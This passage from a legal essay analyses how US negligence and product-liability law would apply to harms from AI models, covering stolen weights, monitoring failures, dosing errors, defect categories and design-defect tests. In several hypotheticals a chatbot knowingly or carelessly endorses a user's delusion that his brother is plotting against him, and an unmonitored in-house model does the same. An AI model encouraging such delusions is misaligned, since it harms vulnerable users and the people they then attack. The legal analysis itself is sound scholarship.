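The result is probably the same if the developer already sells access to the model through a website. Customers receive answers from the model, but the weights stay on the developer's computers, and the thief did not get a copy through that business. The victims would also struggle to find a defect in the model, which may have worked exactly as its designers intended, because the weakness was in the server's security. Under the test in *Ameer*, that weakness looks more like a problem with how the company ran its business than a defect in what it offered the public.

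Under negligence law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care, whether or not they sell anything. But the thief is the more obvious person to blame, and courts sometimes excuse a defendant from liability for a stranger's crime. Ramakrishnan finds that courts often do not excuse the defendant when a criminal has stolen something dangerous from them and the resulting harm was highly foreseeable and especially severe.

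His example is *United States v. Stevens*, a 2008 decision in which the Florida Supreme Court recognised that someone who possesses anthrax has a duty to guard against the risk that a third party will steal it and use it to kill. Section 449 of the second Restatement of Torts gives a reason for this duty. A crime cannot excuse careless conduct if the likelihood of that crime is what makes the conduct careless, and the likelihood of theft is what makes it careless to leave anthrax unsecured.

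How far the comparison extends to model weights is debatable. Anthrax is dangerous in itself, but weights do nothing until someone runs them, and most uses of a capable model are harmless. A developer could argue that its weights are more like a stolen laptop than a stolen pathogen. That argument would be hard to maintain if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could break into hospital networks. The comparison therefore gets stronger as the developer learns more about the harm its model can do. Even then, *Stevens* only helps to establish a duty, and the victims would still have to prove breach and causation.

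Other states may be less receptive to such claims. Missouri's general rule is that nobody has a duty to protect others from a third party's crimes, because such crimes are rarely foreseeable. *Ameer* applied two exceptions. One covers a defendant who knows special facts from which it should realise that its conduct exposes someone to an unreasonable risk from another person. Ameer's mother met this exception by alleging that Lyft knew or should have known about earlier carjackings that followed the same pattern.

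This exception would distinguish between the two developers whose weights the employee stole, because only the one that ignored a written warning knew a special fact of this kind. Patients injured in the hospital attack would have a plausible negligence claim against that developer and a weak one against the other, but probably no product claim against either.

Weights can also be stolen after they leave the developer's premises. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that considers its new model too dangerous to release and lends a copy to a trusted outside group for testing. A malicious member of that group, whom a proper background check would have identified, steals the model. In another version, a foreign adversary intercepts the weights on their way to a government laboratory for classified safety tests. In a real transfer, OpenAI representatives carried a model's weights to Los Alamos National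 Laboratory in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort, though for a different purpose.

Neither loan is a commercial distribution, so the victims would again have to rely on negligence. This result is awkward because safety researchers generally want outside testing as a precaution. In a negligence case, a court can at least take that into account, since it would ask whether the developer chose its tester and courier carefully.

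### When the staff fail and the model does not

Product liability does not necessarily cover everything that goes wrong after a commercial release. Suppose a user gets a public model's help with a cyberattack. The developer uses software to flag suspicious requests and employees to review the flags. The software flags this user, but an overworked reviewer clears the account.

Here the developer has distributed the model, and the court may well accept that it is a product. Even so, Ramakrishnan sees no plausible basis for calling the model defective if people had to do the monitoring and failed. Redesigning the model would not have made the reviewers more attentive. But in a negligence case, a jury could consider the number of reviewers, their training and the quality of the flags together.

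If software had missed the attack instead, the answer might depend on how the developer had set up its systems. A filter built into the chatbot is easy to describe as a component of the product. Ramakrishnan contrasts this with a separate model that monitors the outputs of all the developer's systems and never feeds anything back into them. That monitor would be hard to call part of what the customer received. The victim of the cyberattack would have suffered the same loss in either case and usually would not know which setup the developer had used.

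If courts treated the model, the filters and the reviewers as one product, they would avoid the arbitrary distinction between them. But they would then be deciding whether the company behaved reasonably, which is the test for negligence, rather than whether the product was defective.

### One delusion, several kinds of release

The sale requirement has its oddest effects when the model behaves the same way and only the method of release changes. Suppose a chatbot encourages a man's delusion that a relative is plotting against him, and he attacks his brother.

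The brother can at least try a product claim if the chatbot was public. In that case the developer distributed it commercially, and courts have allowed bystanders to bring such claims for decades, so it does not matter that he never used it. He still has to persuade the court that the chatbot is a product and that the fault lies in its design.

Now suppose the man downloaded the model from the internet, where its developer had published the weights for anyone to use. Whether product liability applies then depends largely on the developer's motive. Companies sometimes give one thing away to increase demand for something else they sell. The Restatement counts a free product as commercially distributed if the supplier provides it to promote some commercial activity, so Ramakrishnan thinks product liability arguably applies to a model released for that reason. If the developer had no commercial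 motive, he thinks product liability almost certainly does not apply.

Courts could drop the commercial requirement, but product liability extends to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who downloaded the model and put it in a free app could then be liable for a defect he had no part in creating. Ramakrishnan considers that much harder to justify than holding the original developer liable, and courts would need a further exception to prevent it.

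Publishing the weights can also make any claim harder to prove. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of who used it and how. If a criminal runs a downloaded copy in private, victims may be unable to show which model was involved. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason to choose the riskier form of release. In his view, strict liability would not remove that incentive, but negligence partly offsets it because a jury can treat the choice to publish as careless.

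In the last version, the man never chooses to use the model. The developer keeps it in-house and has it post on message boards to sell subscriptions to the company's other chatbots. The man gets into a conversation with it there, and it agrees that his brother is plotting against him. This is Ramakrishnan's own example, and he concludes that there has clearly been no sale or distribution of the model that did the harm. The company offered the public only its other chatbots, which played no part in the attack.

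Many people in the industry expect some of the most serious risks to come from models that developers use internally. If courts apply product liability only to products that have been distributed, it will not cover those risks.

Shah and colleagues would classify all these versions the same way, as misalignment if the model in some sense knew that it was feeding a delusion and as a mistake if it didn't. But the claims the brother can bring depend on whether the company released the model. If it sold the chatbot to the public, he may have a product claim. If it kept the model in-house, he has to prove carelessness, and most of the evidence for that is inside the company.

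## Which kind of defect is an AI mistake?

Suppose a 74-year-old woman tells a public chatbot that she has kidney disease and asks how much of a nerve-pain drug she can safely take. Her kidneys remove the drug slowly, so she needs less of it than most people, but the chatbot gives her the dose for a healthy adult. She trusts the answer and takes that dose. The drug builds up in her blood, and she ends up in hospital.

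Shah and colleagues would probably call this a mistake, because nothing suggests that the model predicted the harm its answer would cause. Product liability law has no category for mistakes, so her lawyer has to choose among manufacturing, design and warning defects. Courts are starting to see claims about medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication.

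The patient also has to persuade the court that her complaint concerns a product. If she had found the wrong dose in a book, she would probably lose. *Unsettled Law* (2024) explains that judges in such cases have considered whether the book was readable, which is its intended purpose, but not whether it was accurate. The paper suggests that a chatbot might be different because it is interactive and may give users the answers it predicts they want. We will assume that the court agrees and lets her go on to the question of defect.

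### What the patient would have to prove

To prove a design defect, the patient might offer as a reasonable alternative a chatbot that looks up every dose in a medical database. She must also show that the risk was foreseeable and that the chatbot was not reasonably safe without this feature. Deciding whether it was reasonably safe involves weighing risks and benefits, which courts do in different ways. To prove a warning defect, she must show that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk.

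A manufacturing defect requires something else, a departure from the developer's intended design. If she can prove that, the developer's carefulness is irrelevant.

Suppose the developer had paid pharmacists to spend a year testing the chatbot on dosing questions, and had corrected every error they found. That evidence might well defeat a design or warning claim, but it would not defeat a manufacturing claim. Henderson (1997), who drafted the 1998 Restatement with Twerski, writes in *Restatement Third, Torts* that the test for design defects rests on the same balancing of risk and utility that courts use in negligence cases. The patient's lawyer will therefore want to call the wrong dose a manufacturing defect, and the developer's lawyer will want to call it a design defect.

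At present, the developer has the stronger argument. Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, concludes in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that errors arising from AI's inherent imperfection typically count as design defects. Herbosch would like to change that for at least some of these errors.

### Identical copies, different answers

A ladder with a cracked rivet differs from the other ladders that left the factory, but every copy of a chatbot's model has the same weights unless a file becomes corrupted. The copy that gives a patient a wrong answer is therefore identical to the copies that answer everyone else, which suggests that the error must come from the design.

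But identical copies can give different answers. A language model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is, then usually picks one with some randomness, rather than working out a dose as a calculator would. *User Beware*, a case series on dosing for patients with kidney impairment, warns that repeating a question can therefore produce a meaningfully different dose. The patient may have received the one bad answer in a hundred. If each answer counts as a separate unit of the product, hers looks much more like the ladder with the cracked rivet.

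A proposed statute points in this direction but does not settle the question. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would treat harmful outputs as "the product of the model", whether or not anyone foresaw them. It would keep all three kinds of defect but does not specify which kind a wrong answer is. It would also bar a developer from defending itself by arguing that its model had acted "contrary to its design". That would be an odd defence to a manufacturing claim, since the patient has to prove the same thing.

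The developer could reply that the randomness is part of the design, because it chose the weights and the settings for picking words, so every user faces the same chance of a wrong answer. That is true, but a known failure rate does not rule out a manufacturing defect. A bottling company knows that its machines will occasionally turn out a cracked bottle, and it decides how many bottles to inspect, yet the cracked bottle still has a manufacturing defect. The bottling company differs from the developer, however, in having a drawing of the bottle it meant to make. The developer has no equivalent specification of the answer it meant the patient to receive.

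Other errors are less random. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* tested chatbots on data from real elderly patients. Quality scores ranged from −19.0% to 95.2% depending on the chatbot, and barely changed when the researchers repeated their queries later. The answers got worse, and potentially more harmful, as patients' kidney function fell and the number of their medicines rose, and they also varied with the language of the question. These findings can be consistent with the warning in *User Beware*, because a chatbot's average score can stay steady while its answers to a particular question vary. But a chatbot that consistently does badly on questions about failing kidneys has a flaw that affects every user in the patient's position, just as a design flaw affects every unit of a product.

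In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue that fabricated answers are partly a predictable result of how language models work. They built a small mathematical model of attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a language model gives each earlier piece of text. They then ran it on a simplified version of *Mata v. Avianca*, a real case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The simulation repeated the facts, produced six units of sound legal analysis and then switched to an invented precedent. It always selected the highest-scoring option, so the switch was not due to chance.

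If dosing errors arise in the same way, a developer would find it hard to call them unforeseeable, which would help the patient with a design or warning claim. The answer she received would also look less like a manufacturing defect. But the evidence is limited, because the simulation has a single attention unit and simplified numbers for each type of content, whereas a commercial model has many layers of such units and usually picks words with some randomness.

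The patient's expert could ask the same chatbot her question several hundred times. Her lawyer could present the wrong dose as a one-off error if the chatbot almost always gave the right one, and would have good evidence of a bad design if it almost always gave the wrong one. A chatbot that erred in a third of its answers would fit neither description well. Whatever the error rate, a manufacturing claim would still need an intended design from which the answer departed.

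### Bad data as a bad component

Herbosch looks for that departure in the training data. His argument depends on what counts as the product. On a broad view, the product includes the learning algorithm and the training process as well as the finished model, so the choice of data is part of the design. On a narrow view, the product is only the finished parameters and the operations that turn a question into an answer. Training data is then comparable to a component used in manufacturing, and poor data can be a manufacturing defect.

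Herbosch has an economic reason for wanting courts to take the narrow view. He thinks developers should generally be strictly liable for the harm their systems do, because this would push them to improve those systems and inform users. He makes exceptions for harm that follows from a deployer's informed and voluntary choice, and for systems whose benefits go largely to people outside the transaction. If courts treated inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, many claimants would get strict liability without a new statute. He acknowledges that no established case law supports this treatment, and that the better view may vary with the circumstances, including whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training.

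His argument works well on some facts. Suppose the developer's written plan called for dosing tables from current medical references, and a contractor supplied a file missing the column on kidney function. The data departed from the plan, as the cracked rivet did. This can still be true even though the same file went into every copy of the model, just as a bad batch of steel can spoil every ladder in a factory when the plans are sound.

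Now suppose the developer trained the model, as planned, on whatever medical text it could find online, and much of that text gave only the standard adult dose. The flaw was then in the plans. To find a manufacturing defect, a court would have to compare the chatbot with one trained on better data, which nobody had planned to build. That comparison is very close to the search for a reasonable alternative design.

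Treating the finished parameters as the design is also a problem, because every copy matches them exactly and so cannot depart from them. Developers do not specify the parameters in advance. They set up a training process that finds them, then test the resulting model to learn how it behaves. If the chatbot departed from anything, it departed from what the developer intended before training began, and the patient needs some record of that intention. Herbosch's argument therefore helps her most when the developer planned its data in detail, and she has nothing to compare the chatbot with if the developer kept no plan.

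Even if she had the faulty file, she would have to show that it led to the answer she received. Herbosch notes that incorrect data is only one cause of wrong outputs, and that a well-trained system will sometimes err too. The chatbot might have learned the correct dose from another source and still given her the wrong one.

### When the specification states a goal

Some developers publish a document describing how they intend their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Suppose the patient's chatbot had a specification calling for accurate medical information that takes account of the user's condition. The answer it gave her plainly departed from that specification.

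The wording of *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, the Texas truck case, gives her some support. In the opinion, which CALI reprints, the court required a deviation from the maker's "specifications or planned output". But the part at issue was a bolt, and a bolt's specification sets out how to make it, so an engineer can check a bolt against the specification before anything goes wrong. A behaviour specification, by contrast, mostly describes the results the developer hopes for. If a ladder's plans stated only that the ladder must not collapse, every collapse would be a manufacturing defect, and the distinction the Texas court wanted to protect would disappear.

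Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on AI, develops a similar objection in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), an article summarised in The ALI Adviser. He contrasts AI with airbags, which manufacturers intend to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. An airbag that does so has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger is injured. Developers usually give an AI safety feature a goal, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Any harm the feature was meant to prevent then counts as a departure from the developer's intent and brings strict liability, however careful the developer was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety features.

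Suppose two chatbots would each recommend a dangerous dose to 100 people a year. One developer adds a filter designed to block these doses, and it stops 99 of them. On this view, the person who receives the remaining one wins by showing that the filter failed, without proving that the developer could have done better. The other developer has no filter, and the 100 people its chatbot injures must each prove a design or warning defect.

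It is less clear that this would put developers off building filters. The first developer pays for one injury, whereas the second faces up to 100 claims. Those claims are strong if filters are cheap, because a filter is then a reasonable alternative design. The deterrent would be strongest if design claims against AI developers usually failed or cost too much to bring, which is possible. A court might also find that the first developer's engineers intended to block only 99% of dangerous doses. The filter would then have performed as intended, and the case would be much like the airbag.

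More specific rules would avoid part of the problem. A specification might require the chatbot to consult a drug database before it states any dose, and an expert could check the logs to see whether it did. A breach of that rule is the best candidate for a manufacturing defect in a trained model. But if published rules led to strict liability, developers would have a reason to write vaguer ones or stop publishing them, and researchers would lose a useful source of information about how developers want their models to behave.

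Geistfeld proposes returning to section 402A of the 1965 Restatement. Lawyers widely assume that the section was written with manufacturing defects in mind, but he reads it as a kind of warranty, imposed by tort law, against malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations. A court would ask whether the chatbot had performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, without comparing it to any plan, so the patient would not need the data plan or the specification. She would need to show what people expect of a chatbot that answers medical questions, and she would not win merely because an error had occurred.

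Henderson's 1997 article gives a reason to doubt that this would help her much. He argues that reasonable consumers can expect only a reasonable design with reasonable warnings. If so, a court that asks what consumers expect will end up asking whether the developer behaved reasonably, and the pharmacists' year of testing will become relevant again. For Geistfeld's proposal to give the patient more than that, courts would have to accept that consumers can reasonably expect better performance than a careful developer achieved. The proposal would fit most easily in states such as Pennsylvania, which kept section 402A.

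### Inferring a defect from the failure

The patient may not know what went wrong inside the model. According to The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, many tort scholars think the opacity of AI will usually make it infeasible to prove negligence or a defect. The malfunction doctrine already offers a partial remedy to claimants who can't identify a specific flaw.

Section 3 of the 1998 Restatement lets a court infer that a product was defective when sold if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not solely the result of other causes. The doctrine grew out of a similar negligence rule, which English judges applied in 1863 after a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Section 3 most often helps people whose product had a manufacturing defect and was destroyed when it failed, but Henderson notes that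 it also covers design defects. A claimant who succeeds under it does not have to show which of the two kinds of defect the product had.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court took a narrow view of the doctrine. Millentine Coates was driving a 2002 Ford Explorer in the US Virgin Islands in 2016 when, she said, its airbags went off for no reason and she crashed into a hillside. The airbag control module recorded neither the crash nor the airbags going off. Her expert recommended taking the module apart, but nobody did. In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, Judge Porter (2026) held that she could not rely on section 3 because the car and the module were still available for inspection. The missing data made her case harder, but she could in theory have found the flaw by other means. Porter acknowledged that some courts have applied the doctrine to products that were still available.

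The patient's position is different because she never possessed the chatbot. Its weights are on the developer's computers, and the developer may have replaced that version of the model before she files her claim. She could cite one of the decisions Porter relied on, which would allow the inference when a product is "unavailable or inaccessible". The developer could offer her expert access to the model and argue that she was now as able to look for a flaw as Coates had been. But an engineer who dismantles an airbag module has a fair chance of finding a faulty circuit, whereas an expert with a full copy of the weights may still be unable to explain one wrong answer. *Coates* leaves open whether a court should call such a model "available".

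She is better placed than Coates to show that the defect existed from the start. The Explorer was 14 years old and had been through several accidents and repairs, so Porter found only speculation that any defect dated from its sale. Model weights do not wear out, so a flaw present when she asked her question was also present at release, unless the developer or a deployer had since changed the system.

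The patient's hardest task is to show that a wrong dose is the kind of event that ordinarily results from a defect. Porter accepted that airbags going off on a clear road are some evidence of a defect. But everyone knows that chatbots make errors, and Herbosch argues that an occasional wrong output does not imply that a system is defective. *A Bridge Too Far* (2021), a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a case in which the court rejected the malfunction theory because the failure was a known risk of the product. A developer would surely cite that decision. The patient could answer that this error was of a special kind, because the chatbot gave a dose that ignored what she had told it about her kidneys. If similar questions regularly produced the same failure, the pattern would also be circumstantial evidence of a defect.

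She would need the developer's records to find such a pattern. The Future of Life Institute's bill would require developers to keep logs and test results for at least six years after a model's release. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could assume they would have counted against the developer.

### "The model can make mistakes"

Chatbots commonly display a notice that they can make mistakes. How much the notice protects the developer depends on which kind of defect the patient claims. It should not protect against a manufacturing defect claim, because a maker is liable for those defects even if it took all possible care in marketing the product. For example, a ladder company could hardly avoid liability for a cracked rivet by adding a sticker that says some rivets may be cracked.

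A warning claim depends on whether the notice was adequate. A general notice that any answer might be wrong doesn't tell the patient which answers to distrust. A developer that knew of the research on kidney patients would know that its chatbot was likely to do worse for someone like her. When she mentioned her kidneys, the developer could have displayed a message telling her to check the dose with a pharmacist before taking anything. She would still have to show that she would have followed that advice.

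Developers can't solve the problem by attaching a warning to everything. Herbosch discusses "alert fatigue", in which people who often have to override warnings pay less attention to the ones that matter. A specific warning about kidneys might work partly because the patient has not already dismissed 50 others that day.

The notice has a less certain effect on a design claim. The 1998 Restatement lists design and warning defects separately, so an adequate warning does not automatically excuse a dangerous design. If a cheap database check would have caught the error, the developer would have to explain why it relied on a notice instead. Herbosch nonetheless thinks that adequate warnings might let the developer of an apparently unsafe system avoid product liability, and that they can lower consumers' expectations. Warnings can have a similar effect under Geistfeld's version of section 402A,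 since consumers who know of an inherent danger do not expect it to be completely eliminated. A court that accepted either argument would need to be strict about which warnings are adequate, because otherwise a single sentence at the bottom of the screen could excuse almost any error.

The notice can also help the patient because it is evidence that the developer foresaw errors, and for both a design and a warning claim she must prove that the risk was foreseeable. But the notice makes the error look like a known risk of the product, which weakens any inference that a defect caused it.

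Sometimes the injured person never sees the notice. Suppose a nurse at a clinic had asked the chatbot and passed on the dose. Herbosch explains that a warning generally has to reach the people who use the system or oversee its deployment, not the person it harms. In medicine, warning the physician may be enough. The developer could then have met its duty by warning the clinic, and the patient might have to sue the clinic in negligence for trusting the chatbot. Herbosch would judge that reliance strictly if the clinic had the expertise to check the dose and knew the system's limits.

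## How would the two design-defect tests judge an AI model?

If the patient who took the wrong dose cannot prove a manufacturing defect, she will probably have to argue that the chatbot's design was defective. American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the risk-utility test, which California calls the risk-benefit test, jurors weigh the dangers of a design against its advantages. Under the consumer-expectation test, they decide whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. California lets claimants use either test or both, so its decisions show how the two differ.

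### Risks against benefits

Tobriner (1978) set out both tests for the California Supreme Court in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*. Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine that raises heavy loads on a fork. He was lifting lumber on steeply sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. His workmates shouted at him to jump, and when he did, a piece of falling lumber struck him. His experts argued that the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers, which are arms that reach the ground to steady a machine. The defence's experts replied that the loader was stable on the ground it was made for, and that a seat belt would have made it harder to get out in an emergency.

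The jury found for the defendants, ten to two. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had told jurors to decide whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". Tobriner thought this wording could lead jurors to reject any claim about a product that was no more dangerous than people expected. He held that a design can also be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits.

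California judges now explain this test to jurors through a standard instruction, number 1204, whose 2026 text Ramakrishnan reprints. The claimant has to prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that she suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. She then wins unless the defendant proves that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. Jurors should consider:

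- how serious the potential harm is;
- how likely it is;
- whether a safer alternative design was feasible at the time of manufacture;
- what that alternative would have cost;
- what disadvantages it would have had.

The judge can add other factors. The notes that California Courts published with a 2019 draft of the instruction mention a product's appearance, when looks help to sell it. A developer might similarly argue that a chatbot's warm, agreeable manner is a benefit of its design, even if that manner also makes the chatbot more likely to go along with a user's delusion.

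Tobriner put the burden of proof on the maker because evidence about the feasibility and cost of other designs is technical, and the maker usually has it. That reasoning applies at least as well to AI developers. He also held that a maker can be liable even if it took reasonable precautions, if the design is unsafe in hindsight. The year of testing by paid pharmacists would therefore help the chatbot's developer less in California than in a state whose design test is closer to negligence.

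The 1998 Restatement, by contrast, requires the claimant to prove a reasonable alternative design. In California, jurors weigh a safer alternative as one of several factors, and the claimant can win without proving that one existed. The Restatement's commentary discusses an exception for products so dangerous and of so little social value that the claimant need not prove an alternative, but a general-purpose chatbot is too useful to qualify.

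The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose the patient argues that a filter would have caught the wrong dose, and neither side can say how many good answers the filter would also have blocked. In California the developer probably loses, because it has not shown that the benefits of omitting the filter outweighed the risks. In a state that follows the Restatement, the patient probably loses, because she has not shown that the filter was a reasonable alternative.

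### A hypothetical filter

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot receives 10 billion requests a year, and 40 people a year suffer serious injuries because of its answers. A filter would cut that to 10. Suppose each injury counts as a loss of $10 million, the filter costs $50 million a year, and each harmless request it wrongly refuses costs the user $5. The result depends on how often the filter wrongly refuses requests.

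| | 0.1% of requests wrongly refused | 1% of requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the 30 injuries avoided | $300 million | $300 million |
| Cost of the filter | $50 million | $50 million |
| Number of wrong refusals | 10 million | 100 million |
| Cost of wrong refusals | $50 million | $500 million |
| Total cost | $100 million | $550 million |
| Net result | $200 million gain | $250 million loss |

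The filter is well worth having at the lower rate, so a chatbot without it looks defective, but at the higher rate the developer has a good reason to leave it out. The filter's benefits and drawbacks balance at 0.5%, so if one expert measured the rate at 0.4% and another at 0.6%, their evidence would support opposite verdicts.

The amount a user loses from a wrong refusal matters just as much. A user who can rephrase a question and get an answer ten seconds later loses almost nothing, while a nurse who needs a dose urgently may lose a great deal. If the average loss were $1 instead of $5, a filter that wrongly refused 1% of requests would cost $150 million in total and would again be worth having. Developers and claimants would have good reason to dispute the average loss, because neither could look it up.

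The notes from California Courts quote a 1984 decision about another loader, in which the court compared the risks and benefits of the particular "aspects" of the design at issue, such as the lack of a safety device. The matching comparison here is between the chatbot with the filter and the chatbot without it. A developer might prefer to compare the chatbot's total benefits with its total injuries. If each request is worth $5 to the user, the chatbot produces $50 billion of benefits a year and $400 million of injuries. On that basis, almost no popular chatbot could be defective.

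Instruction 1204 does not require jurors to assign a monetary value to anything, and many would no doubt refuse to trade a serious injury for two million small inconveniences. The calculation is still useful because it shows which facts the lawyers need to prove.

Ramakrishnan thinks product liability encourages courts to favour a product's consumers. This worries him because wrong refusals affect users, while the injuries may fall on strangers. He gives the example of training that would stop an openly released model from helping anyone start a pandemic but would also make it less useful to legitimate biologists. The table gives equal weight to injuries to strangers and users, and jurors would have to do the same for the calculation to work as intended.

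### What could the developer have built instead?

Someone suing over a weak ladder can propose a stronger rivet as the safer design. In a chatbot case, the claimant can propose changing almost any part of the system, but some changes are much easier to test than others.

The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, is probably the easiest to test. Ramakrishnan considers it plausibly part of the design. In his hypothetical, the prompt tells a model to put great weight on pleasing the user, and the model then endorses a user's psychotic delusions. If the developer had kept that version of the model, an expert could rewrite the prompt, rerun the conversation a few hundred times and count how often the model still endorsed the delusions.

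The hypothetical filter is a classifier, a program that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. An expert could test it on a large sample of past conversations to measure the two numbers that matter most in the table, how many dangerous answers it caught and how many harmless ones it blocked. The developer holds the conversations, so the claimant would need a court order to get them.

A claimant could easily show that an age check, like the one missing in *Garcia*, is feasible. But a 14-year-old can type in a false date of birth, so the claimant would also have the harder task of proposing a particular kind of check and showing that it would have kept this child out.

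The hypothetical filter raises the same problem. It would have prevented 30 of the 40 injuries, so with no other information, the chance that it would have saved any given claimant is 75%. That is above the 50% that civil courts usually require, although a court might want more than a bare statistic. A weaker filter that cut injuries only from 40 to 25 would still be worth having, because it would avoid $150 million of harm for the same $100 million. But the chance that it would have saved any given claimant is only 37.5%, so all 40 might lose. A better approach is to run the claimant's own conversation through the filter and see whether it blocks the answer. Ramakrishnan adds that courts often require less proof of causation in negligence cases when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

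Further training is the hardest alternative to prove. A safer model does not exist until someone trains it, and training that removes one fault can introduce another. Tobriner discusses a similar problem with a car whose fuel tank exploded in a crash. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but made the car less safe in more common kinds of crash. A claimant could overcome this problem if the developer's next model no longer made the error and was no worse at anything else, provided the court's rules of evidence let her use that model to support her case.

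She could also point to a competitor's model. In a case about a Chevrolet Camaro, the claimant's experts relied on the Ford Mustang's design, and General Motors replied that this design did not suit the Camaro's overall goals and was not clearly safer in every collision. An AI developer could make a similar argument if the rival chatbot made fewer dosing errors but refused more medical questions.

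Competitors' choices can also help the developer. According to the California Courts notes, a maker may show what others in its industry do if their choices reflect real research into the balance between safety, cost and usefulness. It may not use such evidence just to show that it behaved no worse than its competitors. If every AI developer leaves out a filter to save time, that fact alone should not help any of them.

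Instruction 1204 also requires the alternative to have been feasible "at the time of manufacture". A loader is manufactured once, but UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that an AI system can change after release, which makes it harder to identify a fixed design. If a developer updates its chatbot every month, the claimant will want to treat the last update before her injury as the time of manufacture, because more safeguards were available by then. The developer may prefer the original release date. The claimant has the better argument if the update changed the behaviour that injured her.

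### Do users know what to expect of a chatbot?

A claimant who can use the consumer-expectation test avoids most of this work. She has to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the maker cannot defend the design with expert evidence that its benefits outweighed its risks. She could therefore win even if the filter would have wrongly refused 1% of requests and cost more than it saved.

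Courts have limited the test for that reason. Baxter (1994) explained the limits for the California Supreme Court in *Soule v. General Motors Corp*. Terri Soule broke both ankles when another car skidded into the path of her Camaro. She argued that a wheel had come loose and driven the floor of the car up into her feet. The trial judge let the jurors consider what an ordinary consumer would expect, and they awarded her $1.65 million. Baxter held that this was an error, because ordinary drivers have no idea how a car's frame should behave when another car hits it at a particular speed and angle. Soule kept the money because the experts had argued almost entirely about risks and benefits, so the error had probably made no difference.

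Baxter reserved the test for cases in which everyday experience shows that a product fell below minimum safety assumptions, so jurors need no expert to tell them what to expect. One of his examples is a car that explodes while stopped at a traffic light. An equally obvious chatbot failure might be a pancake recipe that includes poison. When a failure is this extreme, the test resembles the rule against malfunctions that Geistfeld wants to revive. According to *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, the 1998 Restatement effectively discarded that rule.

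Most chatbot cases will be less clear, and the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) suggests how courts might treat them. Mallory Harcourt had owned her Tesla for four days when she left the key fob inside and the doors open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into drive and pinned her against a wall. The car had no start button, and Harcourt did not know about the optional PIN code that would have stopped him. She relied only on the consumer-expectation test, arguing that nobody expects a toddler to be able to start a car.

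The court agreed that this might well be true but still ruled against her. It reasoned that almost every injury is unexpected, so if surprise were enough, every product that hurt someone would be defective. She needed to identify a feature about which ordinary people had settled assumptions, but had not. She also acknowledged that the Tesla was "not a normal car". The trial judge had said that the plaintiff might be right that the car was defective, but she had given up the risk-benefit test, so she had no claim left.

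The patient who took the wrong dose could easily make the same mistake by arguing that a chatbot should not recommend a dangerous dose, which is as broad as "a toddler should not be able to drive a car". She could argue more specifically that people expect a chatbot to consider an illness they have just mentioned. That expectation is reasonable and jurors would understand it, but they would still need an expert to tell them how kidney disease changes the safe dose. The California Court of Appeal also cites a decision that refused to apply the test to a drug's rare side effect because consumers know little about how drugs work. A court would probably apply the risk-benefit test to her claim instead.

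Consumers can form clearer expectations of a product as it becomes familiar. By 1995, one California court thought airbags were common enough for ordinary consumers to have expectations about them, although another court later refused to apply the consumer-expectations test to an airbag in a low-speed crash. Consumers may be forming expectations about chatbots too, but chatbots' behaviour changes with each new version. Someone who knows what to expect when asking a chatbot for recipes may also have no idea what to expect when the same company's agent manages a bank account.

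A developer could also argue that ordinary consumers expect errors from generative AI, which UIC Law Library describes as notoriously unreliable. Tobriner anticipated this kind of argument. He did not want a product's bad reputation to reduce its maker's responsibility, and he cited a decision that a lawn mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though anyone could see the hole. This is one reason for having a second test, the risk-benefit test. A chatbot that is as unreliable as everyone expects can still fail it if a cheap filter would have made the chatbot safer.

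Claimants in California therefore have good reason to plead both tests. The consumer-expectation test best suits failures that jurors can recognise without help. A chatbot's agreement with a user's delusion may or may not qualify. Most people would say a chatbot should not encourage someone to believe that his brother is plotting against him, but they may have no settled view about how well it should recognise a delusion when the user presents it as fact.

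### The product or the people who made it

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that few approaches to AI harm are as promising as product liability, which focuses on defects in products. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, argues that this focus is the problem because it draws attention to unsafe features and away from the people who design, test and maintain AI systems, which lets engineers dissociate themselves from the harm.

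In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) argues that the law of defects can take account of what developers did. She draws on the regulation of medical products and argues that the framework can cope with technologies that keep learning and changing. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, she says that claimants could support a product claim by citing how a developer chose training settings, cleaned data and tested the model.

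Ramakrishnan accepts that they could, but objects that the design test can distort the importance of those choices. He imagines a developer that wrote a faultless system prompt but tested its model too little, and so released it with a hidden tendency to behave badly. Nobody designed that tendency, which emerged in training. If the judge then asks jurors to consider the cost of "an alternative design", they have to turn a complaint about testing into a question about design.

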